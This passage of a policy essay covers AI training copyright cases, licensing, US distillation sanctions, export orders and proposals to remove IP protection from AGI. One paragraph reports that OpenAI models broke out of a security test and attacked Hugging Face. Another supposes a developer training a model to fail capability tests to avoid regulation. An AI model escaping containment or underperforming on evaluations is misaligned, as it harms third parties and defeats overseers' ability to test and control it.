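In Kadrey v. Meta, thirteen authors sued over Meta's Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria was more worried about harm to the market. For example, a model trained on a thousand gardening guides could write new ones for almost nothing, and these could take readers away from the old guides without copying a single sentence. Chhabria thought this kind of harm, called market dilution, could often make training unlawful, and that companies would generally have to pay. But Meta won because the authors had offered no meaningful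 evidence of market dilution.

The authors had also argued that Meta's training cost them licence fees. Chhabria rejected this argument, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), a summary by The Rio Times' automated newsroom. The argument can be circular, because Meta owes a licence fee only if it needed permission, which is what the court had to decide.

### The Westlaw case

Thomson Reuters v. ROSS shows more clearly how copyright can affect a small company. ROSS Intelligence was a start-up that wanted to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Thomson Reuters refused its request for a licence to Westlaw's content, according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026).

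ROSS then hired a contractor to write about 25,000 practice questions, each with several court opinions that answered it. The contractor based many questions on Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries that its editors write for each opinion. ROSS used this material to train a search tool but never showed the headnotes to users. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020.

The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, revised his own 2023 ruling in a *Memorandum Opinion* (Bibas, 2025) and decided most of the copyright claim in Thomson Reuters' favour. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that 2,243 headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair.

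The appeals court found that ROSS had copied the headnotes for the same purpose as Westlaw, to help people find relevant law. ROSS could have trained on the opinions, which anyone may copy, but used the headnotes because it was easier. The court also held that the copying harmed both Westlaw's main business and a growing market for licensing headnotes as training data. Only the nature of the headnotes, which are more factual than creative, counted in ROSS's favour.

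The Third Circuit's view of lost licence fees is in tension with Chhabria's. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* points out that the court considered the use barely transformative, so the same loss might count for less in a case about a language model. The judges also noted that ROSS's tool only retrieved existing passages and couldn't write new text. National Law Review's *Headnote to Self* reports that they called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

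ROSS could lawfully have built its tool without the headnotes, so the ruling doesn't give Thomson Reuters a monopoly over legal research. But ROSS closed in 2021, five years before the appeals court ruled, so even a victory would have come too late to save it. A company like Meta can stay in business while a case is pending.

### Pending cases and European rulings

The largest undecided American case combines twelve lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including one by the New York Times. OpenAI asked the court in September 2026 to rule that training on news articles is fair use. The US Justice Department supports the two companies, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The judge had not ruled by early November.

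Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the publishers are asserting claims over 10.8 million works. If OpenAI lost on every work and paid the usual statutory minimum of $750 for each, it would owe $8.1 billion. Some of the works may not qualify for statutory damages, and OpenAI may win, but a loss of that size would hurt even a leading developer.

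UK copyright law has no general exception that lets companies copy works for commercial training, but a developer can train its model elsewhere. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in the UK. In November 2025, the High Court rejected Getty's claim that the model was itself an infringing copy, because the weights did not store Getty's pictures.

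EU law allows commercial text and data mining unless the copyright owner opts out, while research organisations can mine works for scientific purposes regardless. A court in Munich has twice ruled against AI companies whose models memorised training data. In November 2025, the German music rights society GEMA won a case against OpenAI after showing that ChatGPT would return song lyrics almost word for word. In July 2026, GEMA also won against the music generator Suno, over complete works that Suno's models had memorised.

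These decisions could be harder on open-weight developers than on closed ones. Ostler can filter memorised lyrics out of its own service and change the filter after complaints, but it can't do this for weights that someone has already downloaded. If a court also treats the weights themselves as containing copies, anyone who distributes them could be liable.

### What the Anthropic settlement cost

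Anthropic settled the claims over its pirated library before the trial. The US District Court for the Northern District of California gave final approval in July 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,000 each. By April, copyright owners had claimed 91.3% of the works. The law allows damages of up to $150,000 a work, so in theory Anthropic could have faced a judgment of more than $72 billion.

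When Anthropic agreed to settle in August 2025, it said its revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year. The $1.5 billion settlement therefore came to just under 30% of a year's revenue. The same bill would be fifteen times the annual revenue of a company earning $100 million a year, and would almost certainly bankrupt it. Anthropic could also pay in instalments. Courthouse News reports that it paid $300 million soon after preliminary approval in September 2025 and owed another $300 million just after final approval, with most of the settlement due later.

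However, the amount a company owes depends on how many books it pirated. At the same rate, a company that had pirated 10,000 books would owe $30 million, and one that had trained a model without pirating any would owe nothing.

The settlement covers only Anthropic's past acquisition and copying of the works. The $3,000 per book is therefore not a price for training, which Alsup had already held was fair use. Copyright owners can still sue Anthropic over its models' outputs or over anything it did from 25 August 2025 onwards. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, and the company has stated that none of them was in the training data of any model it released commercially.

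A competitor could buy second-hand copies of the same books instead. At $10 each, they would cost less than $5 million, plus scanning. Under Alsup's ruling, the competitor could then train on them without paying the authors, though other courts may not follow him.

The timing helped Anthropic. It downloaded the books in 2021 and 2022, when it had hardly any revenue, and paid for them after it had become a leading AI company. A start-up that did the same today would face a clear precedent, and investors might be unwilling to take the risk.

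### Licence deals

Some developers have bought permission without waiting for the courts to rule. The legal scholar Kristelia García lists OpenAI's agreements with the Associated Press, Reddit, the news publishers Axel Springer and News Corp, and the magazine publisher Condé Nast, as well as one between Amazon and the New York Times. OpenAI reportedly agreed to pay News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, $250 million over five years.

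That is $50 million a year for one news company's archives, half the revenue of our company earning $100 million. García adds that large developers can offer publishers early access to new AI tools as part of the payment, which a start-up usually can't match. EFF, an American digital rights group, also argues that licensing enough material for a large model at current prices would cost too much for most would-be competitors.

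It is less clear whether the deals have shut out any developers. No study seems to have compared small developers that had licences with those that didn't, or counted projects abandoned because data was too expensive. Developers may also pay partly for convenient access, current articles and freedom from lawsuits, and a rival might manage without some of these. The public prices come from a few famous publishers, so they are a poor guide to what an ordinary website would charge.

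García describes the agreements as exclusive, which would be worse for competition than a high price. But at least some owners sell to more than one developer. Reddit, for example, made deals with Google in February 2024 and OpenAI in May.

### Does strict copyright protect the largest companies?

Carrier and Slater (2025), in *Worried About AI Monopoly?*, argue that requiring licences for training would strengthen the companies that critics of monopoly want to weaken. There is no complete register of copyright owners. Readers own the comments they post under a local newspaper's articles, and old publishing contracts may not make clear whether the author or the publisher controls training rights. A large company can pay lawyers to work out who holds the rights, or use data it already has. Meta's and Google's terms of service let them train on what people post to Facebook, Instagram and YouTube,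 each of which has more than a billion users.

Google also spent hundreds of millions of dollars building a collection of about 40 million scanned books. If other developers can't use pirated collections, they have to scan books themselves. Carrier and Slater think only the largest technology companies could afford to match Google's library.

They doubt that authors would get much in return. Stability AI was worth about $1 billion when its image generator became famous, and it had trained the generator on more than two billion images. If Stability had sold everything it owned and given the money to the artists, they would have received about 50 cents an image. Much of any licence money would go to large copyright owners such as Disney and Universal Music. In the Anthropic settlement, Carrier and Slater expected publishers and lawyers to take more than 60%. The judge later cut the lawyers'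 share to about 6.8%, from the 12.5% they had requested.

The copyright blog Copyhype (2025) replied that this argument is wrong about what causes concentration. AI companies also have to pay engineers, chip makers and power companies, it says, and nobody proposes making engineers work for free to help start-ups. Copyhype also blames the developers for the lack of a working licence market. Meta tried to license books but gave up after finding most of the works it wanted on a pirate site. If developers had to pay, intermediaries could sell collections with the rights already cleared, at different prices for different customers.

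Copyhype adds that data is expensive even without licence fees. Anthropic hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project and spent "tens of millions of dollars" on a similar project, which gave it high-quality text that competitors lacked. It treated the collection's existence as a trade secret.

The example partly supports Carrier and Slater. Anthropic had already downloaded millions of books for free, and the legal risk of using them gave it a good reason to buy and scan printed ones. Copyright therefore probably caused some of the cost that Copyhype presents as unavoidable.

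Copyhype also cites the law professor Jonathan Barnett, who argues that weak copyright can itself concentrate an industry. If anyone may copy a newspaper's archive, the newspaper can't pay for reporting by licensing the archive. The company best able to keep producing news might then be one that subsidises it from another business, such as a search engine or an AI service. The argument is plausible for new journalism, which loses value quickly and costs money every day, but it applies much less to decades-old books.

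Developers trained today's leading models mostly without licences, yet only a few companies built them, so strict copyright can't be the main cause of the present concentration. Computing power and money explain more of it. Strict copyright could still make concentration worse. Start-ups and open-weight developers got within months of the leaders during this period, and they might have found that harder if each had needed thousands of licences first.

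The Wikimedia Foundation's *Why Wikimedia Is Speaking Up in a Major AI Copyright Case* (2026) takes a position between the two. The foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court in the OpenAI case that if training isn't fair use, only the largest or best-funded developers may be able to build models. But it opposes a blanket right for AI companies to ignore licence terms, because publishers would respond by restricting access to more of their work, leaving Wikipedia's volunteers with fewer sources.

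### Compulsory licences for training data

A legislature could instead require owners to license their works for training at a fixed rate. García would require this only after an exclusive deal, in which a publisher could sell one AI company sole access for about six months. Any developer could then use the same material on terms set by law. In the United States, the Copyright Royalty Board, which already sets rates for other compulsory licences, could decide the price.

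García would make the legal rate somewhat less attractive than a normal bargain, to encourage the parties to negotiate. A publisher that disliked the rate could avoid it by not granting exclusive rights to anyone.

That makes the proposal fairly modest but leaves large gaps. A publisher could offer its archive to everyone for $50 million a year, which would exclude small developers without triggering the licence. The proposal wouldn't have helped ROSS either, because Thomson Reuters refused to supply a competitor but gave no rival developer exclusive rights to the headnotes. The rate is also hard to set. If it is too high, start-ups still can't pay it, and if it is too low, developers have little reason to negotiate when they can wait six months.

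In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed a much broader scheme, under which developers could train on any copyrighted work to which they had lawful access, and owners could not refuse. Developers would pay a percentage of their revenue to a central body, which would distribute the money to copyright owners. A government-appointed committee would set the rate.

Charging a share of revenue is much easier on small companies than charging a fixed fee. At a hypothetical 2%, a developer earning $100 million a year would pay $2 million, and one earning $5 billion would pay $100 million. A university that gave its model away might pay nothing. Developers would not have to find millions of copyright owners, and a publisher could not give one developer an exclusive right to train on its works.

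However, authors could no longer refuse to have their work used, even if they object to AI training on principle. The central body would also have to decide how much a novel is worth compared with a photograph or a thousand forum posts, and most payments would probably be tiny. Because the licence would require lawful access, a developer might still have to buy a book or a newspaper subscription before it could use the licence.

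A revenue charge also works poorly for a company that keeps its best model for itself. If Ostler used its AGI to design drugs and sold only the drugs, it could claim it earned nothing from AI. The government would have to apply the charge to part of the drug sales, or the most powerful developer might pay less than a small company selling a chatbot.

### Freeing training data

A law could exempt training data from copyright without changing developers' rights in their own AI systems. It could also deny copyright in those systems and still make developers pay for data. People often treat these policies as the same, but they help different companies.

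Exempting training data from copyright would mainly help developers that can't afford licences or long lawsuits. It would probably matter most for small, specialised and open models, since developers of frontier models already need billions of dollars for hardware. Publishers would also find it harder to strengthen one developer by refusing to license their work to the others.

But permission to copy works would not give developers access to them. Google would not have to share its book scans, and Meta could keep private posts to itself. If publishers put more of their work behind paywalls and sold access by contract, money could matter as much as before. The largest developers would also save the most if they didn't have to pay damages, and they could still keep their models secret. The measure would therefore do little to stop one company from controlling AGI.

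How much authors lose depends on whether AI replaces the works it learns from. Goldstein and Salib argue in *Copyright Should Not Protect Artists From Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that people will keep buying poems by humans as long as AI writes bad poetry, and that once it writes well, society will no longer need copyright to get good poems. They admit that this argument could fail if AI could imitate every style but not invent one, because poets would then have less reason to create new styles. They think AI companies could pay people directly for any original work the companies needed.

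News is a harder case. *Copyright & AI*, an online essay, points out that most of an article's value lies in its facts, so an AI system that reads today's paper and summarises it can replace a subscription. A law could allow training on old articles without allowing a service to copy each day's news for its answers. The New York Times case involves both kinds of use, and a judge could treat them differently.

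### Denying copyright in the resulting AI

Denying copyright in AI systems would remove less protection than it appears to, because American law already gives no copyright in purely machine-made outputs, and copyright in weights is doubtful. Goldstein and Salib think copyright is unnecessary for these outputs because AI makes them so cheaply. Ostler would still protect its weights by keeping them on its own servers.

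A broader ban that also covered ordinary software could make AI less open. *Copyright & AI* predicts that companies would stop giving customers programs they could legally copy, and would run everything on remote servers instead. The ban would also make licences such as the GPL unenforceable. The GPL lets anyone use and change a program but requires those who distribute a modified version to share its source code. Without copyright, the author would have no right to impose that condition, so a large company could take an open project's code, improve it and sell the result without sharing its changes.

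A narrower law that denied copyright only to weights would avoid most of this damage. It would mainly affect developers that publish their weights with conditions, such as a ban on certain uses, because they would have to enforce those conditions by contract alone.

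## How governments extend or take over exclusive control

A government can help a developer keep rivals away from its model, or decide for itself who may use the model. The US government did both in 2026. If IP law gave it these powers, exempting AGI from IP law would restrain governments as well as companies.

### A bill to punish foreign distillers

The main proposal in Congress is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April 2026. As introduced, the bill would protect closed models with American owners from "model extraction attacks", in which somebody takes a model's capabilities without authorisation to build or improve another model. The attacker must also have evaded an access restriction, used false credentials, or broken terms of use that forbid training other models on the model's answers.

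Meeting any one of these criteria is enough to make a company an attacker. A foreign company that opened an account with Ostler in its own name and paid every bill would still count as one if it trained a competing model on the answers in violation of Ostler's terms. Officials could infer its purpose from the number and pattern of its questions, or from how closely their timing matched the development of its own model.

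The bill would give the State Department 180 days to work out, with other agencies, which foreign companies had carried out such attacks and which had supplied the attackers with fraudulent accounts. The department would publish the attackers' names on its website for up to five years. Within 210 days, the Commerce Department would report to Congress and publish advice on detecting attacks. By the same deadline, a committee of agencies would vote on whether to put offenders on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that restricts access to US technology. The president could also freeze any property they had in the United States, but the bill would not let Ostler sue anyone.

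The bill names China and Russia and lets the State Department add certain other countries. But it also defines any foreign company that carries out an attack as an "entity of concern". Under that definition, a French start-up that distilled Ostler's model could face sanctions, while an American one that did the same could not.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The committee amended the bill and approved it by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. It was still not law in mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three other measures on China to the annual defence bill. All three concern chips or chipmaking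 equipment, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

Supporters of H.R. 8283 cite security and trade. Huizenga pointed to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model and called extraction a theft of American IP. The lobbying group FDD Action (2026) sees distillation as a loophole in US chip export restrictions, because a Chinese company can copy a model instead of training its own. Hansen argues that the bill would give American developers more time to make their models safe. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that developers also worry that imitations could undercut their prices and take their customers.

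The main objection to the bill is its reliance on terms of use. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), critics consider these a poor basis for federal sanctions because they are private contracts that vary between companies and change often. The critics would limit the bill to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also fear that officials would rely on AI companies' accusations when compiling the public list, and want the government to publish a summary of the evidence in each case.

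The first objection is strong. US courts disagree about whether a developer can enforce a ban on distillation even against its own customers. H.R. 8283 would back the same ban with the threat of national sanctions without settling that question. If Ostler had allowed customers to train small models on its answers and then withdrew permission, foreign customers who continued could face sanctions even though Congress had not changed the law.

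### Official guidance and China's reply

On 23 April, the day after the committee vote, the White House science office sent federal departments a memorandum about foreign distillation. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, wrote that groups based mainly in China were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models, Asia Times reported. The government promised to tell AI companies about the distillers' tactics, help the companies coordinate their defences, and consider ways to hold the distillers accountable. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, called for more specific penalties and for rules on distillers' access to advanced chips.

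Kratsios also warned that distillers could strip out a model's security protections, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η Ουάσιγκτον κατηγορεί την Κίνα για εκστρατείες κλοπής τεχνολογίας* (2026). This is a serious concern. Ostler might train its model to refuse to help with a cyberattack, but a competitor that wanted only the model's programming skill would not need to copy the refusals. But an American competitor could leave them out just as easily, and H.R. 8283 would not apply to it. The choice of targets therefore suggests that rivalry with China matters at least as much as missing safeguards.

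Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced a milder bill on 22 October, which went to the House science committee. Their AI Cyber Defense Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them. NIST would have to start consulting companies within 180 days, but MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* notes that the bill sets no deadline for writing the standards.

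Harrigan argues that the bill is needed because of free-riding. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports his fear that China will stay six to twelve months behind, spend 5% to 10% as much by copying, and overtake the United States once American investors run out of money. In most measurements from 2026, open-weight models are only three to seven months behind closed ones, so the American lead may be shorter than he thinks, which would leave American developers even less time to recover their costs.

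Voluntary standards could make it harder to copy a model by distillation, though they would not forbid it. A method that detects coordinated questions from a Chinese company would probably also detect them from an American start-up. The start-up would face no sanctions, but Ostler could close its accounts.

In July, after Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for Chinese companies that committed IP theft. He did not wait for H.R. 8283, so the bill seems mostly to add a duty to investigate and a public list to powers the government already claims. China's commerce ministry called the threats "AI hegemonism" and promised "all necessary measures" if the United States harmed Chinese interests, according to NDTV's *China Accuses US Of "AI Hegemonism" Amid Row Over Copied Models*.

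The ministry gave a fuller answer on 9 September, a day after three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in an advisory. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation*, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique and said that American companies had reported distilling Chinese models extensively. It also accused the agencies of tying the interests of individual companies to national security, and of endorsing unfair contract terms that exclude whole countries. It repeated its threat of countermeasures but did not say what they would be.

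The ministry has an interest in defending Chinese companies, and it did not address the alleged use of fraudulent accounts in its answer. Its complaint about contract terms is harder to dismiss, because under H.R. 8283, whom the US government could punish would depend on which countries an American company chose to serve.

### The dispute over open-weight models

The US government also considered limiting Americans' use of Chinese models. Moonshot added to the pressure to act when it released its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred to ban particular Chinese models on security grounds rather than all of them.

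On 24 July, a group of technology companies published a letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models* (Ergocun, 2026) reported 25 signatories that day, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. OpenAI had not yet signed, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he was "glad to see this". The next day, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (Xinhua, 2026) reported 32 signatories, including OpenAI. Google DeepMind signed later. Elon Musk gave the letter his "full support", though his company SpaceX did not sign.

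The signatories admitted that nobody can recall weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They opposed a ban, arguing that it would leave customers dependent on a few suppliers, that outsiders can't see how a closed model might fail, and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They also asked policymakers to treat ordinary distillation as a legitimate technique and to address unlawful copying through narrower rules.

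An incident earlier that month supports the point about defenders. OpenAI models broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5, but the model's safeguards could not distinguish the company's defensive work from an attack. The company then contained the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. This is one case, told by a company that signed the letter and depends on open models for its business, but it shows that a ban could remove a tool when somebody urgently needs it.

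Anthropic did not sign the letter when it came out. Its June *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) had supported letting the government block unsafe deployments, provided the process was transparent, fair and set out in law. Anthropic was writing about its own models, but the same principle could apply to open-weight models, which are harder to withdraw if they prove dangerous.

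Critics suspect a commercial motive. The New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter. The day before the letter appeared, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said that he had taken no part in any talks with the administration about a ban. The Decoder points out that cheap Chinese models put pressure on both companies' prices. But many signatories would also profit from getting what they asked for. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, and many of the letter's backers want to weaken OpenAI and Anthropic.

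Open-weight models substantially shorten the closed developers' lead. If the US government banned the best Chinese ones, American customers might have to wait longer or pay more for an alternative to Ostler's model. Ostler would gain exclusivity without a new patent or copyright. Customers elsewhere could keep using the banned models, and so could Americans willing to break the law.

### Secrecy orders

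Some powers let the US government restrict American inventors and developers themselves. The power most closely tied to IP comes from the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The patent office shows defence agencies applications that might affect national security. If an agency concludes that publication would be harmful, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it repeatedly. An inventor who violates an order can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years. Inventors can claim compensation for losses caused by an order or for the government's own use of the invention.

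Suppose Ostler applied for a patent on a much cheaper way to train models. A secrecy order could stop Ostler from publishing the method while the army used it. Competitors would learn nothing from the application, as with the secrecy orders of the Second World War.

Ostler could avoid this risk by not applying for a patent, and it already keeps most of its methods out of patent applications for commercial reasons. The government could therefore use the Act against a developer that wanted patents, but hardly at all against one that relied on trade secrets.

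### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

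The department did not publish the order or explain it in public. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company said the method had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other companies' models could find without any bypass. It thought applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious reason to play down the problem, and because the order was unpublished, outsiders could not check its account against the government's.

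Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the directive. This law lets the Commerce Department send a company a private letter requiring a licence for exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but had never used one to keep a commercial AI model from all foreigners.

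In late June, the department let a small group of American cybersecurity companies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the previous two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, among other commitments.

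For a few days, the government decided which companies could use one of the most capable AI models, without holding a public hearing or owning any rights in the model. Its aim may have been sound. But with AGI, officials could use the same power to reserve the system for themselves and a few approved companies, and nobody outside would know why.

Export controls are a limited way for a government to take over AI. The Commerce Department could stop Anthropic from serving foreigners, but the letter did not give it the weights or make Anthropic's staff work for it. The order could take effect within hours because the models ran on computers Anthropic controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, people abroad could have kept their copies.

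### Compelling a developer to supply the state

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president a more direct power to require companies to accept national defence contracts and fulfil them before other orders. In 2023, President Biden used the act in an executive order that required developers of very large models to report on their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

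In February 2026, the Defense Department, also called the Department of War, threatened to invoke the Act against Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department instead designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep a supplier out of military work. When the June order came, this history led some people to suspect that the government was singling out Anthropic, according to Just Security.

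Congress wrote the Defense Production Act with goods such as steel and aircraft parts in mind. The Act might let the government get priority access to a model that Ostler already sells, but it is less clear that it would let the government make Ostler retrain the model to obey orders it now refuses. If it did, the government would gain the obedient system that makes concentrated control dangerous, even though Ostler would keep all its patents and copyrights.

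### How much of this depends on IP

| Measure | What it relies on | Would it survive if patents and copyright did not apply to AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions under H.R. 8283 | Security law, together with developers' contracts and access controls | Yes |
| Entity List | Export-control law | Yes |
| Ban on particular open-weight models | Security grounds | Yes |
| Secrecy order | A patent application | Probably not for AGI, since developers would have little reason to apply |
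| Export order of June 2026 | Export-control law | Yes |
| Defense Production Act | The government's power to place priority orders | Yes |

H.R. 8283 comes closest to enforcing IP, and its supporters call distillation theft. But it defines a model's owner as an American who can control access to it through IP rights, contractual rights or both, so Ostler would qualify through its terms of use alone. Even if a legislature also abolished trade secret protection, the bill would still cover a foreign company that used false accounts to get round Ostler's restrictions.

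Bessent justified the threat of sanctions as a response to IP theft. Abolishing IP in AGI would make that justification harder to defend, but he could still call distillation a threat to security, as Kratsios did.

There is little historical evidence that IP itself gives states concentrated control of AI. The Atomic Energy Commission held its monopoly after Congress had abolished the relevant private patents, and today's government could control AGI without owning any patents. IP matters more when governments protect it for their own companies, which makes it harder for foreign competitors to catch up.

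Weaker IP protection could even lead developers to work more closely with the state. If Ostler could no longer sue an employee who took its weights to a competitor, it would have a stronger reason to ask for government security at its data centres or for sanctions against people who copied its model. In return, officials could ask for a say in who uses the model.

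## Proposals to limit, license or suspend intellectual property in frontier AI

Hardly anyone has argued publicly that patents and copyright should not apply to AGI. Dorsey and Musk wanted to delete all IP law and did not single out AGI. The closest to an explicit demand is the *Petition to Prohibit the Ownership of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, posted on Change.org in March 2025. It asks legislatures to forbid any company, government or person from owning an intelligence that reaches human level, or treating one as a corporate asset. Its reasons concern the AI more than those who control it, since it compares owning an AGI to slavery. The petition does not cover what would happen to existing patents or to the weights, and it seems to have attracted only eight signatures.

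Other writers have proposed narrower changes. Some would make developers share particular things with rivals or the public, and others would transfer AGI to public ownership.

### Disapplying IP for AGI

Nobody seems to have drafted a law that would remove IP protection from AGI, so any account of its terms is speculative. A simple version would stop courts from enforcing patents, copyrights and trade secrets in a system once a regulator had classified it as AGI. Rivals could then use the developer's patented methods, its former engineers could share its secrets with a new employer, and anyone who obtained the weights could run them.

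Ostler would keep its locked servers, data centres and customer contracts. Hacking and burglary would still be crimes, so a thief who took the weights could go to prison. But a company that bought the weights from the thief might be free to use them.

A law that suspended only patents and copyright would not help thieves in this way, but it would change little because developers rely mainly on secrecy. Rivals could even learn less, since companies like DeepMind would have one less reason to disclose their methods, though researchers sometimes publish them anyway.

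Some lawyers want to change IP law in the opposite direction. Glinsky (2022), in *The Potential for Positronic Machines as Inventors*, calls for an entirely new IP framework for AGI because present US law allows only human inventors. But Kop (2020), in *AI & Intellectual Property*, opposes adding more layers of rights and thinks contracts and a generous reading of fair use can fill the gaps. *Copyright & AI* proposes the minimum protection needed to promote progress, a standard that could support either side. By that standard, AGI should have no IP protection if companies would build it without any, but nobody has measured whether they would.

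### Deciding which systems are AGI

A law about AGI needs a test that a court can apply. The petition covers any intelligence that meets or exceeds "human-level cognition", a standard that a judge would find hard to apply. Existing rules for advanced AI tend to rely on things that are easier to measure. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

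However, computation is a poor guide to ability. Moonshot nearly matched GPT-5 using far less computation. A threshold set at the leader's level would miss followers like Moonshot, and one low enough to include them would also cover many models that are nowhere near AGI.

Regulators could test ability directly, but Ostler would have a reason to fail the tests. Suppose the law applied to any system that could do 90 out of 100 kinds of office work as well as a typical professional. Ostler could train its model to refuse accounting, tax and legal work, so that it passed only 88 tests, and sell those skills as separate models. It could also keep its best model away from the testers. Ostler would spend more on staying below the threshold if it had more to lose by reaching it.

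To prevent this, the law could treat all the models and tools a company can combine as one system, including those it uses only internally. It could also presume that any system above a certain amount of computation is an AGI unless the developer proves otherwise. But inspectors would then need access to the developer's servers and staff, which is a much bigger intervention than changing IP law.

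Another approach would follow the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which left some patents enforceable only against peaceful uses. Ostler could then enforce its patent on a training method against a company making spam filters but not against one building AGI. Courts would still need to define AGI, and the spam-filter company would now have an incentive to claim that its real goal was AGI to avoid paying royalties.

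### Compensation for lost secrets

The takings clause of the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court held that the clause can protect trade secrets. Pesticide makers had to submit research data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register their products, and the EPA used the data when it considered competitors' products. The Court held that the agency owed a maker compensation for this use if the law guaranteed secrecy when the maker submitted the data.

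An order to publish Ostler's weights would take more from it than the EPA took from Monsanto, because publication would end their secrecy entirely. Musser found only one case of a court striking down an entire statute for taking trade secrets. In that case, Philip Morris v. Reilly, a federal appeals court rejected a Massachusetts law that would have made tobacco companies disclose their formulas with no way to claim compensation. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought disclosure wiped out the property's whole value, which is always a taking, while the other thought that rule applied only to land and instead weighed the loss of value, what the companies could reasonably have expected when they invested, and the nature of the government's action.

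Musk's xAI made this argument in December 2025, when it sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish general information about their training data, including who owns it and how they collected it. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that publishing such general information threatened any trade secret, and xAI appealed. Weights are far more specific than a list of data sources, so a developer ordered to publish them would have a much stronger case.

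The government might have to pay less for cancelling patents. In 2006 an appeals court ruled that a patent owner cannot bring a constitutional claim when the government infringes the patent, and in 2018 the Supreme Court described patents as "public franchises" that the government can cancel in some circumstances. Scholars still disagree about whether the takings clause protects patents. A law that only refused to grant new patents would be safer, because it would not take anything that someone already owned.

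It is less clear what the government would owe if it suspended trade secret law without ordering anyone to publish. Ostler would lose the right to sue but could still guard its secrets, so they would keep some of their value. The government would also have a stronger case if the suspension covered only systems trained after the law passed, because developers could not claim they had invested expecting protection.

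Musser suggests ways to reduce the legal risk of disclosure laws. A legislature could let developers claim compensation through arbitration, which the Supreme Court accepted in Monsanto. It could also require developers to submit information to get a licence to operate, without promising to keep it secret, though some scholars think the government can't make a company give up its property for a licence. Courts have also allowed some uncompensated takings in emergencies and given states more freedom when they protect public health.

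Having an arbitrator set the price would not make it affordable. In Xu and Shulman's example of an AGI that cost $1 trillion, a copy of the weights was worth at least $50 billion to a single rival. If the government published the weights, the owner could claim for lost sales to every rival.

### International limits

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have to follow the TRIPS agreement of 1994, which sets minimum standards for intellectual property. If one member breaks them, another can bring a complaint and may eventually retaliate with trade restrictions.

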